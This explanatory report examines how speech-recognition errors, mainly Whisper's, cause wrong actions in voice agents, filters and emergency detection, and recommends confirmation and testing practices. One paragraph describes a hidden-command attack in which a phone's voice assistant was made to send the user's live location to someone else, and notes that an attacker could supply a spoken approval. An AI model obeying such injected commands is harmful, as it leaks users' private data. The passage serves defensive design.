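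Only some transcription errors change what a deployed system does. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, gave transcripts of 594 requests to a language model that had to choose the right software function and fill in its details. It chose the right action 82.3% of the time with correct transcripts and 74.9% of the time with Whisper large-v3's transcripts, which had a WER of 6.3%. The speech was synthetic, so a noisy room with real speakers could cause a larger drop.

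The table compares real recognition errors with edits made to see which words mattered. Each edit changed one word in the correct transcript of one of 210 requests.

| Type of word affected | Loss of correct actions after an edit (points) | Real errors followed by a wrong action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 25.7 | 48 |
| Number, time or date | 21.9 | 34 |
| Name | 17.1 | 29 |
| Word showing what the user wants | 12.4 | 26 |
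| Other detail the function needs | 9.5 | 18 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 | 9 |
| Other unimportant word | 1.4 | 7 |

An error in a negation did roughly nine times as much damage as an error in a function word, although both count equally towards WER. The last column combines errors from Whisper and two other recognisers. Some of those transcripts contained several errors, so the listed word may not have caused every failure.

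Many of these failures would be hard for software to detect because the resulting requests are still valid. In 216 cases, an edit turned a correct action into a wrong one. Of these, 103 had a wrong value, such as setting a thermostat to 32 degrees instead of 22, and 42 used the wrong function. Only six produced malformed output.

### Filters and agents with no attacker

Clustered errors are bad for a moderation filter, even though they help commands. If Whisper gets a banned word wrong 20% of the time, a filter that searches for it will miss about one in five recordings that contain it once. If a speaker says the word three times and the errors are independent, the filter will miss all three only 0.8% of the time. But if loud music covers the whole recording, Whisper may get all three wrong together, and the miss rate could be much closer to 20%.

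Invented text creates the opposite problem: the filter may flag someone for words they never said. Most invented text consists of stock phrases that would probably pass a filter, but Koenecke and colleagues also found invented descriptions of violence. A larger model doesn't necessarily solve this. In Aparin and colleagues' tests on audio without speech, Whisper small hallucinated on 72.63% of the clips, and large-v3 did so more often. A platform should therefore check the audio before penalising a user over a transcript.

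Systems that listen for emergencies can miss real calls for help or raise false alarms. In Moser and colleagues' benchmark, noise caused errors in medical words that could affect treatment. *Noise-Agnostic Multitask Whisper Training for Reducing False Alarm Errors in Call-for-Help Detection* (2025) adapts Whisper to recognise calls for help. Training the model to classify background noise as well made detection more reliable, so identifying the type of noise can help determine whether a system should respond.

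Voice agents add more steps where an error can cause trouble. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 213 scenarios involving airline customers, healthcare employees and IT support. To pass on accuracy, an agent had to leave the database in exactly the right state, follow its instructions and say important details correctly. A separate test covered how well it handled the conversation. No system passed more than half of its trials on both measures.

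Accents and background noise lowered some of these scores by as much as 0.314 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results show that an agent can fail often without an attacker, partly because of speech recognition errors. Because the callers were simulated, the results don't measure how often live services fail.

### Confirmation, abstention and testing on site

Confirmation works best when it covers the details most likely to cause harm if misheard. Wang and colleagues' results suggest reading back numbers, names and negations instead of the whole request. If the system asks "Send fifty pounds to Anna?", a user who said "fifteen" or "Hannah" can catch the error, which they couldn't do if it only asked "Shall I go ahead?"

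Checking each detail as the caller gives it can also help. In *τ-Elicitation*, a workflow that validated each field and retried errors got every field right in 82% of tasks. Validation catches mistakes such as an account number with too few digits, but not a wrong number that happens to be valid, so a high-risk request still needs the user's approval.

A spoken "yes" is a weak form of approval because recognisers handle such short utterances badly, and the noise that spoiled the request may still be there. An attacker could also supply the reply. In one demonstration in *Piggybacking on Perception*, a user asked a commercial phone's Doubao assistant about the weather and a travel route, while a hidden command made the phone send its live location to someone else. An on-screen button would be a safer way to approve such an action, as long as the voice agent can't press it.

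Asking too often makes a voice agent tiresome, so the decision should depend on the stakes. If p is the probability that the agent has misunderstood, and asking would reveal the mistake, then asking is worthwhile when

p × cost of a wrong action > cost of asking

If a mistaken bank transfer is 200 times as bad as an extra question, the agent should ask whenever the probability of a mistake, p, is above 0.5%. If playing the wrong song is only twice as bad as an extra question, it should ask when p is above 50%.

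Estimating p is the difficult part. Whisper can give high probabilities to phrases nobody said, so its confidence score isn't enough on its own. A developer can combine that score with the measured noise level, a speech detector and the error rates found in tests under similar conditions. The P90 elbow that Tay and colleagues propose can mark the point where the agent should decline to act. For rare and serious mistakes, though, the developer should base that limit on wrong actions instead of WER.

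These tests should take place where people will use the system, with the same microphone, audio software and Whisper settings. For a railway station kiosk, testers should record several people at normal distances during both quiet and busy periods. They should also make recordings with nobody speaking, to measure how often the system acts on invented text.

A successful demonstration is weak evidence that a system is reliable. In EVA-Bench, the share of scenarios an agent got right at least once was typically 44 percentage points higher than the share it got right every time. A developer who wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of commands cause a wrong action needs about 300 independent trials with no wrong actions. Repeating one person's recording 300 times wouldn't count, because the results might not apply to other voices or kinds of noise.
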